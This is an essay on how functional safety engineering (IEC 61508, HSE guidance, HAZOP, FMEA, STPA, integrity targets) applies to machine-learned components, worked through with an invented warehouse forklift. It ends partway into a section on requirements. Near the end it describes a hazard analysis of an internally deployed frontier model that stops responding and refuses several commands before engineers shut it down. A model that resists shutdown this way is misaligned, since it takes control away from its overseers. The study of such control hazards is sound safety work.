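# Safety engineering of programmable electronics and what it offers machine learning

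## What engineers learned when computers took over safety functions

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical equipment, uses an electric motor as an example in its basic guide to the subject (IEC, 2004). A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

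Engineers developed most of today's safety practice for computer-based systems in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers began to replace relays and hardwired circuits in protective functions. They call a computer-based control or protection system a programmable electronic system (PES), a term that covers everything from the sensor to the actuator. Their rules are now in the international standard IEC 61508 and the industry standards that build on it. Machine learning introduces learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit rules. Anyone who deploys one where it could injure people, or who must judge such a deployment, needs to know how much of the older practice still applies.

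Consider, as an example, an invented warehouse forklift that drives itself among people on foot. A camera feeds a learned detector, and a controller applies the brakes when the detector identifies a person ahead. All figures given for this forklift are assumed, not measured. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety-Related Applications* (2011), a text from the 1990s that the International Labour Organization later put online, describes earlier driverless warehouse vehicles on marked tracks that people could cross at any time. Those vehicles used ultrasonic or laser scanners and a safety bumper to stop. Such scanners measure the distance to any object, whereas the forklift's detector has to tell a person from a pallet.

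### From relays to programs

A relay circuit protects through fixed connections. When a temperature switch opens, a relay drops out and a valve closes. An engineer can list the ways each part fails and work out what the whole circuit will do in each case. *P.E.S*, a mid-1980s paper by Fulton and Barrett, two engineers at the chemical company Albright & Wilson, used a batch reactor to show what such a circuit could not do. Operators charge the first reagent and the catalyst, then feed in a second reagent no faster than the cooling system can remove the heat. If the reaction fails to start, the second reagent builds up in the vessel, and if the reaction then starts late, the heat can exceed the available cooling. A hardwired trip acts only when the temperature is high, and by then the unreacted material is already in the vessel. A computer can compare the heat that the added material should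 have produced with the heat that the cooling water has removed, and shut the feeds when the two figures diverge, before the temperature rises.

Engineers could build a computer's safety logic out of relays, but every extra relay adds a chance of a false trip, and operators stop trusting a system that trips for no reason. Computers could also test themselves far more often than a technician could.

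Fulton and Barrett believed the technology was reliable but conceded that "we cannot in practice measure or predict its reliability or its modes of failure". Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had just published draft guidelines that called for a reliability assessment of safety equipment. A firm could calculate a figure for a simple relay circuit from component data. Only the largest companies could assess a programmable electronic system, so in practice the computer needed a hardwired back-up. Fulton and Barrett thought that industry was giving up real protection to get a number it could calculate, and their argument has some merit.

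### What the inspectors found

HSE's engineers found that companies were introducing computer control badly, though HSE did not oppose the technology itself. Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* (1989) lists the regulator's worries: doubtful planning, requirements that supplier and user understood differently, no satisfactory way of validating software, poor installation, diagrams that no longer matched the plant, weak maintenance procedures and patchy training. Jones was particularly worried about small and medium-sized firms, which tended to rely on contractors who did not understand the chemistry, while the firms themselves did not understand the electronics. Inspectors also met what he called the "black-box" syndrome, the belief that there could be no problems now that a computer was running the plant. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable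 Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), which dates from the 1990s, gives much the same list and adds "evidently justified concern" about the competence of the people involved.

Jones drew on about fifty accident and incident reports. Roughly half involved software, a category in which he included inadequate specifications and unauthorised changes to the program. About a third involved how information passed between the computer and its operators, and about a third arose in maintenance. Only a tenth stemmed from computer hardware. These proportions deserve little weight because the categories overlap, the log covered just a few months, and HSE had not selected the reports as a representative sample. The small share for hardware is still notable because component failure was what reliability engineers knew how to calculate. About two years later, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*,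 Jones reprinted the list of worries and remarked that industry did not seem to be learning.

Better management could fix much of this, but three further problems came from the technology, and HSE's engineers kept pointing them out for years. Failure modes are complex and not always predictable. Testing is necessary but not sufficient. For complex systems that contain software, the probability of failure is difficult, and often impossible, to quantify.

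Brazendale (1995) reasoned in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that programmable electronics have too many failure modes to test them all, so a system in service may receive a set of inputs that the designer never tried. The ILO Encyclopaedia article on applications gives the example of a very simple controller with 32 on-off inputs and 1,000 paths through its program. The inputs have 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion, so testing every combination on every path would take 4.3 × 10¹² tests, or 1,362 years at 100 tests a second.

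Engineers do not need to test a bridge under every possible load, because a beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, attributed the main difference between computers and older machinery to the discontinuous nature of digital logic, which means a program can handle the values 8 and 10 correctly and fail at 9. A successful test of software therefore supports only limited claims about untested cases. They also held that engineers must assume that even surprisingly small programs contain design faults.

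The third problem left regulators without their usual measure. No method of calculating software failure had won wide acceptance, so they fell back on rules about how people should design, write and maintain the software. Much of the standards' content comes from that decision.

### Two kinds of failure

Random hardware failures come from wear. Contacts corrode and capacitors dry out, and because parts differ slightly, they fail at different times. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the owner of a thousand relays can count the failures per year and plan for them. All other failures are systematic by definition. They come from mistakes in specification, design, software, installation or maintenance, and they recur whenever the same circumstances recur.

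Brazendale and Lloyd, in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, retell an accident described by the chemical safety specialist Trevor Kletz. The programmers at a chemical plant had instructions to make the computer respond to any alarm signal by sounding the alarm and leaving all control variables unchanged. One day, just after reactant had gone into the reactor, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held everything constant, including the flow of cooling water, which was still low. While the operators looked into the oil problem, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

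According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a faulty component had produced the low-oil signal. That was a random failure, the kind a maintenance department can count and expect. Holding the cooling water flow constant was a systematic failure. The program was following its specification, so any alarm at that stage of the batch would have had the same result every time. The company had carried out a formal hazard study of the reactor, but Kletz found that the people responsible did not understand what went on inside the computer, and the programmers were unsure what it meant to keep the variables as they were.

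The two kinds of failure call for different defences. Duplication works well against wear. If each of two independent channels fails on one demand in a hundred, both fail together on about one in ten thousand. But Brazendale points out that if both channels run the same program with the same mistake in its specification, they fail at the same moment. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two or more protections at once. A second camera on the forklift protects against a broken camera, but it does much less against a detector that misses crouching people if both cameras feed copies of that detector.

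Engineers set separate requirements for what a protection must do and how dependably it must do it. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. In an IEC example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system must cut power to the motor and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. Safety integrity is the likelihood that the system will perform the safety function satisfactorily when needed. How much integrity the blade guard requires depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The IEC defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest), each with its own range of tolerable failure probabilities. The blade guard in the example is assigned SIL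 2. The forklift's safety function is to brake for a person, and the requirement applies to the brakes and wiring as much as to the detector.

Most of the mistakes in HSE's later analysis of 34 control-system incidents were made before the equipment entered service, so a final inspection would have come too late for many of them. Engineers therefore use a safety lifecycle, which divides the work into ordered phases. In the draft standard that Brazendale described in 1995, they first define the scope, analyse the hazards and write overall safety requirements, then allocate those requirements to particular systems. They then design, build, install, validate, operate and maintain the systems, and finally decommission them. If they modify anything, they return to whichever earlier phase the change affects. Suppose the warehouse narrows its aisles, so that people step out closer to the forklift.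 The vehicle hasn't changed, but its stopping distance was part of the original analysis, so the lifecycle requires someone to return to that analysis before the new racks go up.

### The 1987 guidelines and the road to IEC 61508

HSE had issued a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981. In August 1984 it consulted industry on three draft documents about programmable systems, as Bell (1986), in *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems*, records. A minister told Parliament that December that publication would follow in 1985, according to Hansard (1984). It came in June 1987, the date that Bell, Clark and Pearson (1988), in *Safety related programmable electronic systems*, give. At the centre of the guidelines stood a procedure of six steps, which Brazendale and Lloyd list and which would run as follows for the forklift:

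1. Analyse the hazards. The vehicle may strike someone in an aisle, or pin them against a rack.
2. Identify the safety-related systems. Here they are the camera, the detector, the controller and the brakes, together with any fence or bumper that the site relies on.
3. Decide how much safety integrity those systems need, given how badly and how often people could come to harm.
4. Design the systems to meet that level.
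5. Analyse the integrity of the design. Jones describes this step as an audit by means of a progressive questionnaire.
6. Check the result against the level chosen in step 3.

Step 5 was awkward for software because HSE treated every software failure as systematic, which left no failure rate to calculate. HSE instead offered sixteen checklists with more than a hundred questions. The checklist for software specifications covered whether someone other than the writers had checked the specification against what the users need. It also covered whether the specification set out each safety function, the action on an illegal command, and what happens when power fails and returns, and whether it gave the expected range of every input variable and the action required when a value falls outside that range. Honest answers would show a company where its specification had gaps, but not how likely the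 system was to fail.

The guidelines had no legal force. Jones explained that a company could choose another, equally effective method, and that an inspector would take any enforcement action because a danger remained under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, not because the company had departed from the guidelines. He later judged that the six steps would probably have exposed many of the faults behind the accidents on HSE's files. This judgement came in hindsight from the guidelines' own publisher and did not rest on a comparison of plants that followed the steps with plants that did not.

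HSE itself thought the checklists were not detailed enough. A research project it had commissioned confirmed that knowledge of suitable software techniques was patchy in British industry, and in 1989 Brazendale and Lloyd proposed a framework of integrity levels for software. Each level would set requirements for every stage of development, and each requirement would list one or more sets of methods that could satisfy it. For the highest level, a developer might write the specification mathematically and prove the design against it or, if the program was small enough, test every path through it. They numbered the levels with 1 as the highest, the reverse of the later convention, and had not decided whether there should be three or four. They also left open how to match a probability of failure to a software development method. This was reasonable, because a method describes what developers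 did, and estimating from that how often the product will fail depends largely on engineering judgement.

Responses to the 1987 guidelines showed a demand for one generic standard, and the work moved to the IEC, where it became draft IEC 1508. The draft kept the idea of graded methods. Its software design table, which Brazendale reproduces, highly recommends a modular approach at all four safety integrity levels (SILs). Design and coding standards are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended above it, while formal mathematical methods become highly recommended only at SIL 4. Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the draft among other standards of the time and objected that conformance with a standard could not by itself confirm that a system was fit for its purpose.

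The IEC published the first edition in parts between 1998 and 2000, with the number changed to 61508. *Safety standards* (Process Engineering, 2002) reported that it had replaced the 1987 guidelines as the basis for designing safety-related systems in Britain. *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) called it an emerging key standard in many industrial sectors. A revision was under way by then, and the second edition followed in 2010.

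Some of those involved expected further problems. Around 1991 Jones observed that most computer applications so far had used quantitative methods, so a person could in theory follow the program step by step. He was less sure of expert systems, which apply stored rules of human judgement, and of "neural computers which supposedly have the capacity to think for themselves". He asked on what basis such systems would draw their inferences. In 1995 Brazendale listed expert systems and fuzzy logic as technologies that the standard had yet to incorporate.

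### How a learned component is made

To make the forklift's detector, its developers first collect images, say 200,000 from three warehouses. People label each image by whether it shows a person in the forklift's path. The developers then choose a model, a mathematical function with, say, 20 million adjustable numbers called weights. The function multiplies the pixels' brightness values by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear step. It repeats this process layer by layer and finally produces a single score *p* between 0 and 1. A higher score is a stronger indication of a person.

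The weights begin as random numbers, and so the first scores are worthless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how far a score lies from its label. With *y* = 1 for an image that shows a person and *y* = 0 for one that does not, a common choice is

*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If the image shows a person and the score is 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. At a score of 0.9 it is about 0.11. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little that way:

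*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over small batches of images, many thousands of times. Then the developers freeze the weights, measure the errors on images they had held back from training, and pick a threshold, say 0.5, above which the forklift brakes. A large language model comes out of much the same loop, with text in place of images and the next fragment of the text in place of the label. Developers release such models without one defined task or setting, which is why people call them general-purpose models.

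Programmers write the code that trains and runs the detector, and a reviewer can read it, but it only describes how to multiply, add and adjust weights. The same code, trained on different images and labels, would produce a detector of damaged pallets. This one responds to people because of its 20 million weights, none of which anyone chose. In a conventional controller, a reviewer might find a line that applies the brakes when an obstacle is nearer than two metres, and can ask why the distance isn't three. The detector has no line about people who crouch or carry boxes. Researchers have had partial success in working out what parts of a trained network respond to, but this is more like studying an organism than reading a design.

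### The known problems in a learned system

Under the old definitions, when a model misses a person, the failure is systematic, because no part has worn out and the same image put through the same weights will produce the same miss. In daily use the misses will still look random, because the camera never records exactly the same image twice. Ordinary software also has systematic failures that look random in use.

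Failure modes are even harder to predict in machine learning. When an engineer finds a fault in a conventional program, she can often trace it to a line and work out which other inputs lead there. She can't do this when a learned detector misses a person in a dark coat. The cause may be the coat, the shadow behind it, or some combination that no one would think to describe. Fulton and Barrett were reassured that a corrupted program usually stops altogether, because designers can arrange for the process to stop with it. But a detector that misses someone keeps running normally, and the controller receives the same signal as it would from an empty aisle.

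Distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use, has only a partial precedent in conventional systems. The appearance of the images may change, as when the warehouse replaces its lamps or the staff put on winter clothes. The mix of images may change, as when a new packing line brings in more people who kneel, a posture that was rare in the training images. The right answer may also change, as when the site puts up a fence and people behind it no longer count as being in the vehicle's path. Conventional systems also fail outside the conditions they were designed for, and the HSE checklist addressed this with its question about out-of-range inputs. One line of code can check whether a temperature is in range, but a similar check on pixel values would not flag an image of a kneeling man in poor light, because its values are as ordinary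 as those of any other image. Developers can state an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, but specifying "normal warehouse lighting" does not enable the forklift to detect a change in the lighting.

The arithmetic of testing the 32 inputs also applies to the detector, with larger numbers. A grey-scale camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, contains about 2.5 million bits, so the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits. Most of those images are meaningless speckle, so the count overstates the difficulty. A bigger problem is that the detector has no readable branches. The tester of a conventional program can use its branches to group inputs that the program treats alike, then try a few from each group. There is also no complete written definition of what a person looks like in pixels, so the labels, with their omissions,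 have to serve as the specification. If no one photographed a person lying on the floor, that case is likely to be missing from both the training images and the test images.

Because testing had limits, HSE's engineers shifted their effort to earlier stages of development, where the emphasis, according to Brazendale, was on preventing mistakes rather than finding them by testing. For a learned component, some of this earlier work can be inspected as easily as before: the choice of warehouses, the instructions to the labellers, the training code and the threshold. But the finished detector's behaviour also depends on the training run, which has no design steps for a colleague to review.

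Regulators in the 1980s had no accepted figure for the failure rate of software, but developers of learned components nearly always have one. Suppose that the forklift's detector misses 50 of 10,000 held-back images that show people, a rate of 0.5 per cent. That rate describes the detector's performance on those images, but does not by itself give the chance that the forklift fails to brake, because a person approaching the vehicle appears in many images in a row. If ten successive misses were independent, the chance of all ten would be about 1 in 10²³. But the images show the same person in the same coat under the same lamp, so if the detector misses the person in one image, it will probably miss them in the next nine too. At worst, the chance of ten misses stays at 0.5 per cent. The test result does not show where the true chance lies between those two figures, and after a distribution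 shift even the 0.5 per cent may no longer apply.

Changes were also a problem in conventional software. Littlewood and colleagues noted that discontinuous logic makes the effect of any change much less predictable than in older machinery. A programmer who corrects one line can at least show that the other lines have not changed. If the forklift's developers add a thousand images of kneeling people and retrain the detector, nearly all the weights may change, and the new detector may miss people whom the old one recognised.

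## Finding the hazards and setting a safety target

A buyer learns very little from a detector's miss rate of 0.5 per cent without knowing what a miss can lead to and how often that would be tolerable. Engineers try to work out both before they design anything. They use hazard analysis to decide what a safety function must do, and risk assessment to decide how dependably it must do it. The IEC guide says that functional safety is only one way of dealing with a hazard, and that removing the hazard by design comes first. If people and forklifts could be kept in separate aisles, the detector would be needed much less. In the invented warehouse they have to share aisles, so the forklift needs its automatic brake.

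### Ways of looking for hazards

Chemical companies commonly hold a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of people who know the plant goes through its drawings one section at a time and combines each process variable, such as flow, temperature or pressure, with every word on a fixed list. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists eleven of these guide words: no, more, less, as well as, in part, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. "Reverse" and "flow" together give backflow, for example. Working through the list leads the team to discuss deviations that nobody would otherwise have raised. For each combination that makes physical sense, they work out what could cause it, what would happen next and what protection the plant has.

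The hazard study of Kletz's reactor was a HAZOP. A team that applies the guide word "less" to the flow of cooling water will soon identify the overheating that occurred, and will readily think of a stuck valve or a failed pump as the cause. It is less likely to think of a program that holds the flow low because of a gearbox alarm. The reactor could have overheated without anything breaking, since a real shortage of oil would have had the same effect as the false signal. Brazendale and Lloyd concluded that software is not a safety problem by itself, and that any safety analysis of it must include the machine or process it controls.

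Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts list. An analyst writes down every way each component can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole machine. If the forklift's camera cable breaks, the controller stops receiving images, and it can detect this and brake. If the contacts of a brake relay weld together, the forklift may not brake at all, so the designer might add a second relay. An analyst might have caught the reactor's fault by tracing a false low-oil signal through the program, if they had a correct account of what the program did.

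The method suits the detector less well. The analyst can write "misses a person" in its row, but the detector can miss a person without any part breaking, and no catalogue gives a failure rate for it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI researchers have borrowed FMEA without recognizing its purpose. Hardware engineers use it on parts whose random failures they can measure, and a part-by-part search misses failures that arise when working parts interact.

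System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, starts from commands. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards, meaning states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what carries them out and what feedback returns. A controller in this drawing can be a program, a person or a whole team. They then go through every command and look for four ways in which it could cause a hazard. Last, they look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command. For the forklift and the reactor, the unsafe commands might look like this:

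| How the command becomes unsafe | Forklift: "apply the brakes" | Reactor: "raise the cooling flow" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The controller does not brake with a person ahead | The program leaves the flow low while the reaction heats up |
| Given when it does harm | The forklift brakes hard for a shadow and drops a raised load | Extra cooling stalls the reaction, and unreacted material builds up |
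| Wrong time or order | Braking starts when the person is already too close | The flow rises only after the temperature has run away |
| Wrong duration | The brakes release because the detector loses the person for a few images | The flow drops back before the reaction has finished |

A program that freezes every valve on any alarm is enough to explain the missing cooling command, even if no component fails. The forklift's column also shows a tradeoff in tuning the detector. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch more people will also make the forklift brake for more shadows, which is itself a hazard when the load is raised.

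Companies in aviation, rail, defence and car-making already use STPA. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. They judged that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The estimate was made in hindsight by people who used the method, and it concerned service reliability, not injuries.

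### Harm when nothing has broken

Car makers had to deal with this kind of harm when they began to rely on cameras and radar. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise in a road vehicle even though nothing has malfunctioned, because the specification is incomplete, the sensors and algorithms cannot handle the situation, or someone misuses the vehicle in a foreseeable way. ISO 26262, the version of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, still covers faults. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They change the design or restrict its use to deal with the known hazards, and they search for unknown ones through analysis, testing and driving.

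The distinction also applies to a warehouse forklift, although the standard itself doesn't. Suppose the detector misses a man kneeling in poor light. The camera works, the weights are the ones the developers approved, and the brakes would have stopped the vehicle if the controller had applied them. Under the older definitions this is a systematic failure. But an investigator who looks for the mistake behind it, as one would with the reactor's program, may find only that the detector was not good enough at recognising kneeling people.

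Perception models usually fail this way. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, give several reasons in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Distance, darkness and fog make images ambiguous whatever software processes them. Training data have gaps, and the people who label them make errors. Training also favours common cases, because it reduces the average loss, which a rare posture hardly affects. And a model can come to rely on incidental features of its training images. Researchers found, for example, that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. The report concludes that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect" and that designers must allow for their errors elsewhere in the system.

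A hazard analysis for the forklift therefore has to include conditions that make a detector fail when nothing in it is broken, as well as broken cables and welded relays. The guide words still help developers identify images they should collect, such as scenes with "less" light, "part" of a person behind a rack, or a load carried "as well as" a person. Among the few attempts to adapt such methods, Khlaaf lists a 2015 proposal by Zendel and colleagues, who used HAZOP to check test data for computer vision. No list of these conditions will be complete, because new objects and new ways of moving turn up even in a warehouse that stays within its stated operating conditions.

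### How dependable the brake must be

Once the team has a safety function, it has to decide how much failure is tolerable. This depends on the severity of the injury and the frequency of exposure, as it did for the blade guard. The ILO Encyclopaedia also lists the number of people exposed, how long they are exposed and their own views of the hazard. No formula turns these factors into a number, so companies reach one through the law, regulators' guidance, industry standards and discussion between the parties. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) quotes one such figure from a reliability textbook, an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours for a heavy lorry on a motorway.

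IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels on two scales, and which scale applies depends on how often the equipment needs the safety function.

| Level | Low demand (once a year or less): chance of failure when called on | High demand (more than once a year) or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
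| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A rarely used protection can be broken for months before anyone needs it, so engineers care about the chance that it will work then. If a pressure vessel needs its emergency valve once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years, the valve can be allowed to fail on one demand in 500, which is SIL 2. When a protection is needed often, its failure soon leads to harm. For this case, *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a help page from the automation equipment maker Omron, treats the rate of dangerous failures as equal to the rate of the hazardous event.

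The three figures in the forklift example are assumptions. The forklift runs for 4,000 hours a year. On average, once every 100 hours, only the automatic brake prevents it from seriously hitting someone. The company will tolerate 5 serious hits per 10 million hours.

The brake faces 4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 such encounters a year, so the high-demand scale applies. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour lies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and the target is SIL 2. For one vehicle it amounts to a serious hit every 500 years, and for a fleet of 50, one every ten years. To find how many encounters the brake may miss, divide the tolerable rate of hits by the rate of encounters:

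(5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour) ÷ (1/100 per hour) = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000.

With 40 encounters a year, a detector that misses one person in a hundred would lead to 0.4 serious hits a year, or one every two and a half years for each forklift. Its miss rate of 0.01 is 200 times the target of 0.00005. That is a large gap to close by training alone, so the forklift will need some protection besides the detector.

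The low-demand column is only for functions that face at most one demand a year, so looking up 1 in 20,000 there and reading off SIL 4 is an easy mistake. The 1 in 20,000 also has to cover the whole chain from camera to brakes. For hardware, Schneider Electric, another equipment maker, states that the dangerous failure rates of all the parts must add up to no more than the limit. If the brakes, wiring and controller together account for 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, that leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the detector, which may then miss only 1 encounter in 25,000.

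The encounter rate is probably the least certain figure, because nobody can count near misses reliably before the forklift is in use. If narrower aisles doubled the rate to one encounter every 50 hours, the permitted miss rate would halve to 1 in 40,000, even though the detector and the tolerable risk stayed the same.

### From encounters to images

Developers measure a detector's performance on images, but the target above applies to encounters. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to convert between the two for an aircraft braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network detects "No Entry" signs in camera images and warns the crew. The crew also watch for the signs, so the safety assessment rates a missing or false warning as minor and allows it once in 1,000 flight hours.

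Engineers then use a fault tree to divide up this allowance. They start from the unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it, giving each a share. Missed detections get 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the figure for each taxi operation is half that, 2 in 10,000.

The system has time to process 12 images of a sign while the aircraft can still stop. It confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, which means that it fails if the network misses seven or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

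*P* = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. *P* reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little tighter, at 0.1. So a network that misses one image in ten could, on this reasoning, satisfy a target of 2 failures in 10,000, because a few misses among 12 images don't matter.

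At *p* = 0.1 the formula gives about 5 in 100,000, which happens to match the forklift's 1 in 20,000. But the formula assumes independent images, and Pai acknowledges that successive images of one scene are not independent, so the match doesn't show that a detector with a 10 per cent miss rate per image is enough for the forklift.

Suppose, for example, that in 99 encounters out of 100 the detector misses the person in about 9 per cent of images, more or less at random. In the remaining encounters the person wears something that the detector handles badly, and it misses them in 90 per cent of images. The average miss rate per image is still 10 per cent. But in those encounters the detector almost always misses the person in at least seven images out of 12, so the forklift fails to brake in about 1 encounter in 100. That is 200 times the target, even though the detector has the same average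 miss rate per image that seemed to meet it.

Pai accepts assuming independence to set a requirement, but not to show that the requirement has been met. For that, developers must use realistic sequences, with all their correlations. This is reasonable, but only if the requirement for the whole encounter stays in the specification. Pai keeps it there and lists it first. A developer who kept only the image score would lose its connection to safety. The score also depends on the probability formula used to derive it. An earlier analysis of the same braking system used a different formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, almost twice Pai's figure.

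Pai also departs from normal practice by putting a neural network in a fault tree. Aviation engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware, but they control the risk from software by developing it rigorously. Khlaaf had argued two years earlier that fault trees, like FMEA, do not suit AI systems because AI failures are not random. Pai accepts that the network always gives the same answer to the same image, and gets a probability from the inputs instead. The probability is the share of images that the network gets wrong, with each image weighted by how often it occurs in use. This definition seems sound, but it ties the probability to a particular airport or warehouse. No one can do the weighting without knowing where the model will be used and what inputs it will receive.

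### Models without a defined use

Khlaaf makes this her main objection to safety claims about general-purpose models. The forklift calculation relied on running hours, how people move in the warehouse aisles and what happens to someone the vehicle hits. The developer of a large language model has no comparable information at release. One customer may use the model to draft letters and another to advise on doses of medicine. Khlaaf argues that without an operational design domain, the number of possible applications makes evaluating risk "intractable". She draws a comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose. Dietterich came to a similar view in 2025, arguing that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain except in narrow applications,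 and that the technology changes so often that the possible harms change with it.

She also warns against equating safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A system can follow its instructions and still cause harm, as the reactor's program did. An assurance that a model behaves as its developer intended therefore does not replace a hazard analysis.

Khlaaf's remedy is to assess each use separately. The analyst fills in a table with the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, any protected group it affects and the assets at stake. In one entry, for a skin-cancer classifier, the hazard is that the training data leave out some groups of patients, the trigger is its use on darker skin, and the effect is a greater risk of missed cancers. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods, which she considers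 an unsolved problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Several researchers have since tried STPA, which Khlaaf had named as a useful complement, on general-purpose models. Mylius first reviewed the safety frameworks of the companies that build the most capable models, and found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius then applied STPA to a language model used inside an AI company, and reports that it revealed causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Much of the analysis concerned the people, filters and monitors around the model, so it could proceed without an explanation of what happens inside the network. Mylius suggests using STPA as a check on the tests that companies already run, and thinks that language models could do part of the work because the procedure is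 regular.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to a frontier model that a company uses internally. One command it analyzes is a software engineer's order to shut down a running copy of the model. The engineer may fail to give the order when the model has stopped responding to chat messages, or may give it only after the model has refused several commands. It is also unsafe to shut down a model that is working normally, or to act before it is clear that the model has stopped responding. An emergency procedure that only tells staff to switch the model off when in doubt would not address the last two cases.

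Language-model agents can operate other programs, so they may leak private data or overwrite important records. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026) propose finding such hazards with STPA, deriving safety requirements from them, and writing those requirements as formal limits on where data may flow and in what order the agent may use its tools. Software can then enforce these limits. For example, a rule might stop an agent from sending external messages after it has opened a customer's file. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the language-model tools that some engineers now use for hazard analysis.

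This work answers part of Khlaaf's objection. Analysts can find specific, preventable hazards around a general-purpose model without understanding its weights. But they chose a setting first: a model inside a company, an agent with certain tools, or an aid for safety engineers. That is close to what Khlaaf recommended, and it means much of the hazard analysis falls to whoever deploys the model. If the forklift's maker replaced the detector with a general-purpose model that can interpret images, the encounters, the tolerable rate and the limit of 1 miss in 20,000 would all stay the same.

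The engineer with the power to shut down a model has no such limit to meet. STPA lists unsafe commands but doesn't give their rates. To set a target, the company would need to estimate how often a model stops responding in a way that only a shutdown can contain, and decide how often it could tolerate a shutdown that comes too late.

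## Writing requirements for behaviour learned from data

A limit of 1 miss in 20,000 encounters sets how dependable the forklift's brake must be. Its developers also need a specification, a written statement of what the system has to do in each situation. In HSE's study of 34 control-system incidents, poor specifications caused more failures than anything else. The study first appeared in 1995, and the second edition, *Out of control* (2003), kept the analysis unchanged. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a notice for facilities managers, gives the percentage of primary causes in each phase, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

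| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |

Accounts of the study differ. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes 60 per cent of the failures to mistakes "built in" before use, which is roughly specification and design together. Erdmann (2008), in *How functional safety helps to save lives*, reports 37 incidents and attributes more than 60 per cent to inadequate specifications alone, apparently conflating two figures. Each incident accounts for about three percentage points, so specification would still come first if HSE had classified a few cases differently, but the order of the smaller groups could easily change.

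### What a written requirement contains

The ILO Encyclopaedia gives a typical requirement for a conventional system: when the temperature reaches a value *x*, valve *y* shall open to let water into the vessel. HSE's 1987 checklist for software, which Brazendale and Lloyd reproduce, covered much more, including the action to take on out-of-range inputs. If a sensor that normally reads between 0 and 150 °C suddenly reads −40 °C, a wire has probably broken, and the specified action might be to open the valve and sound an alarm.

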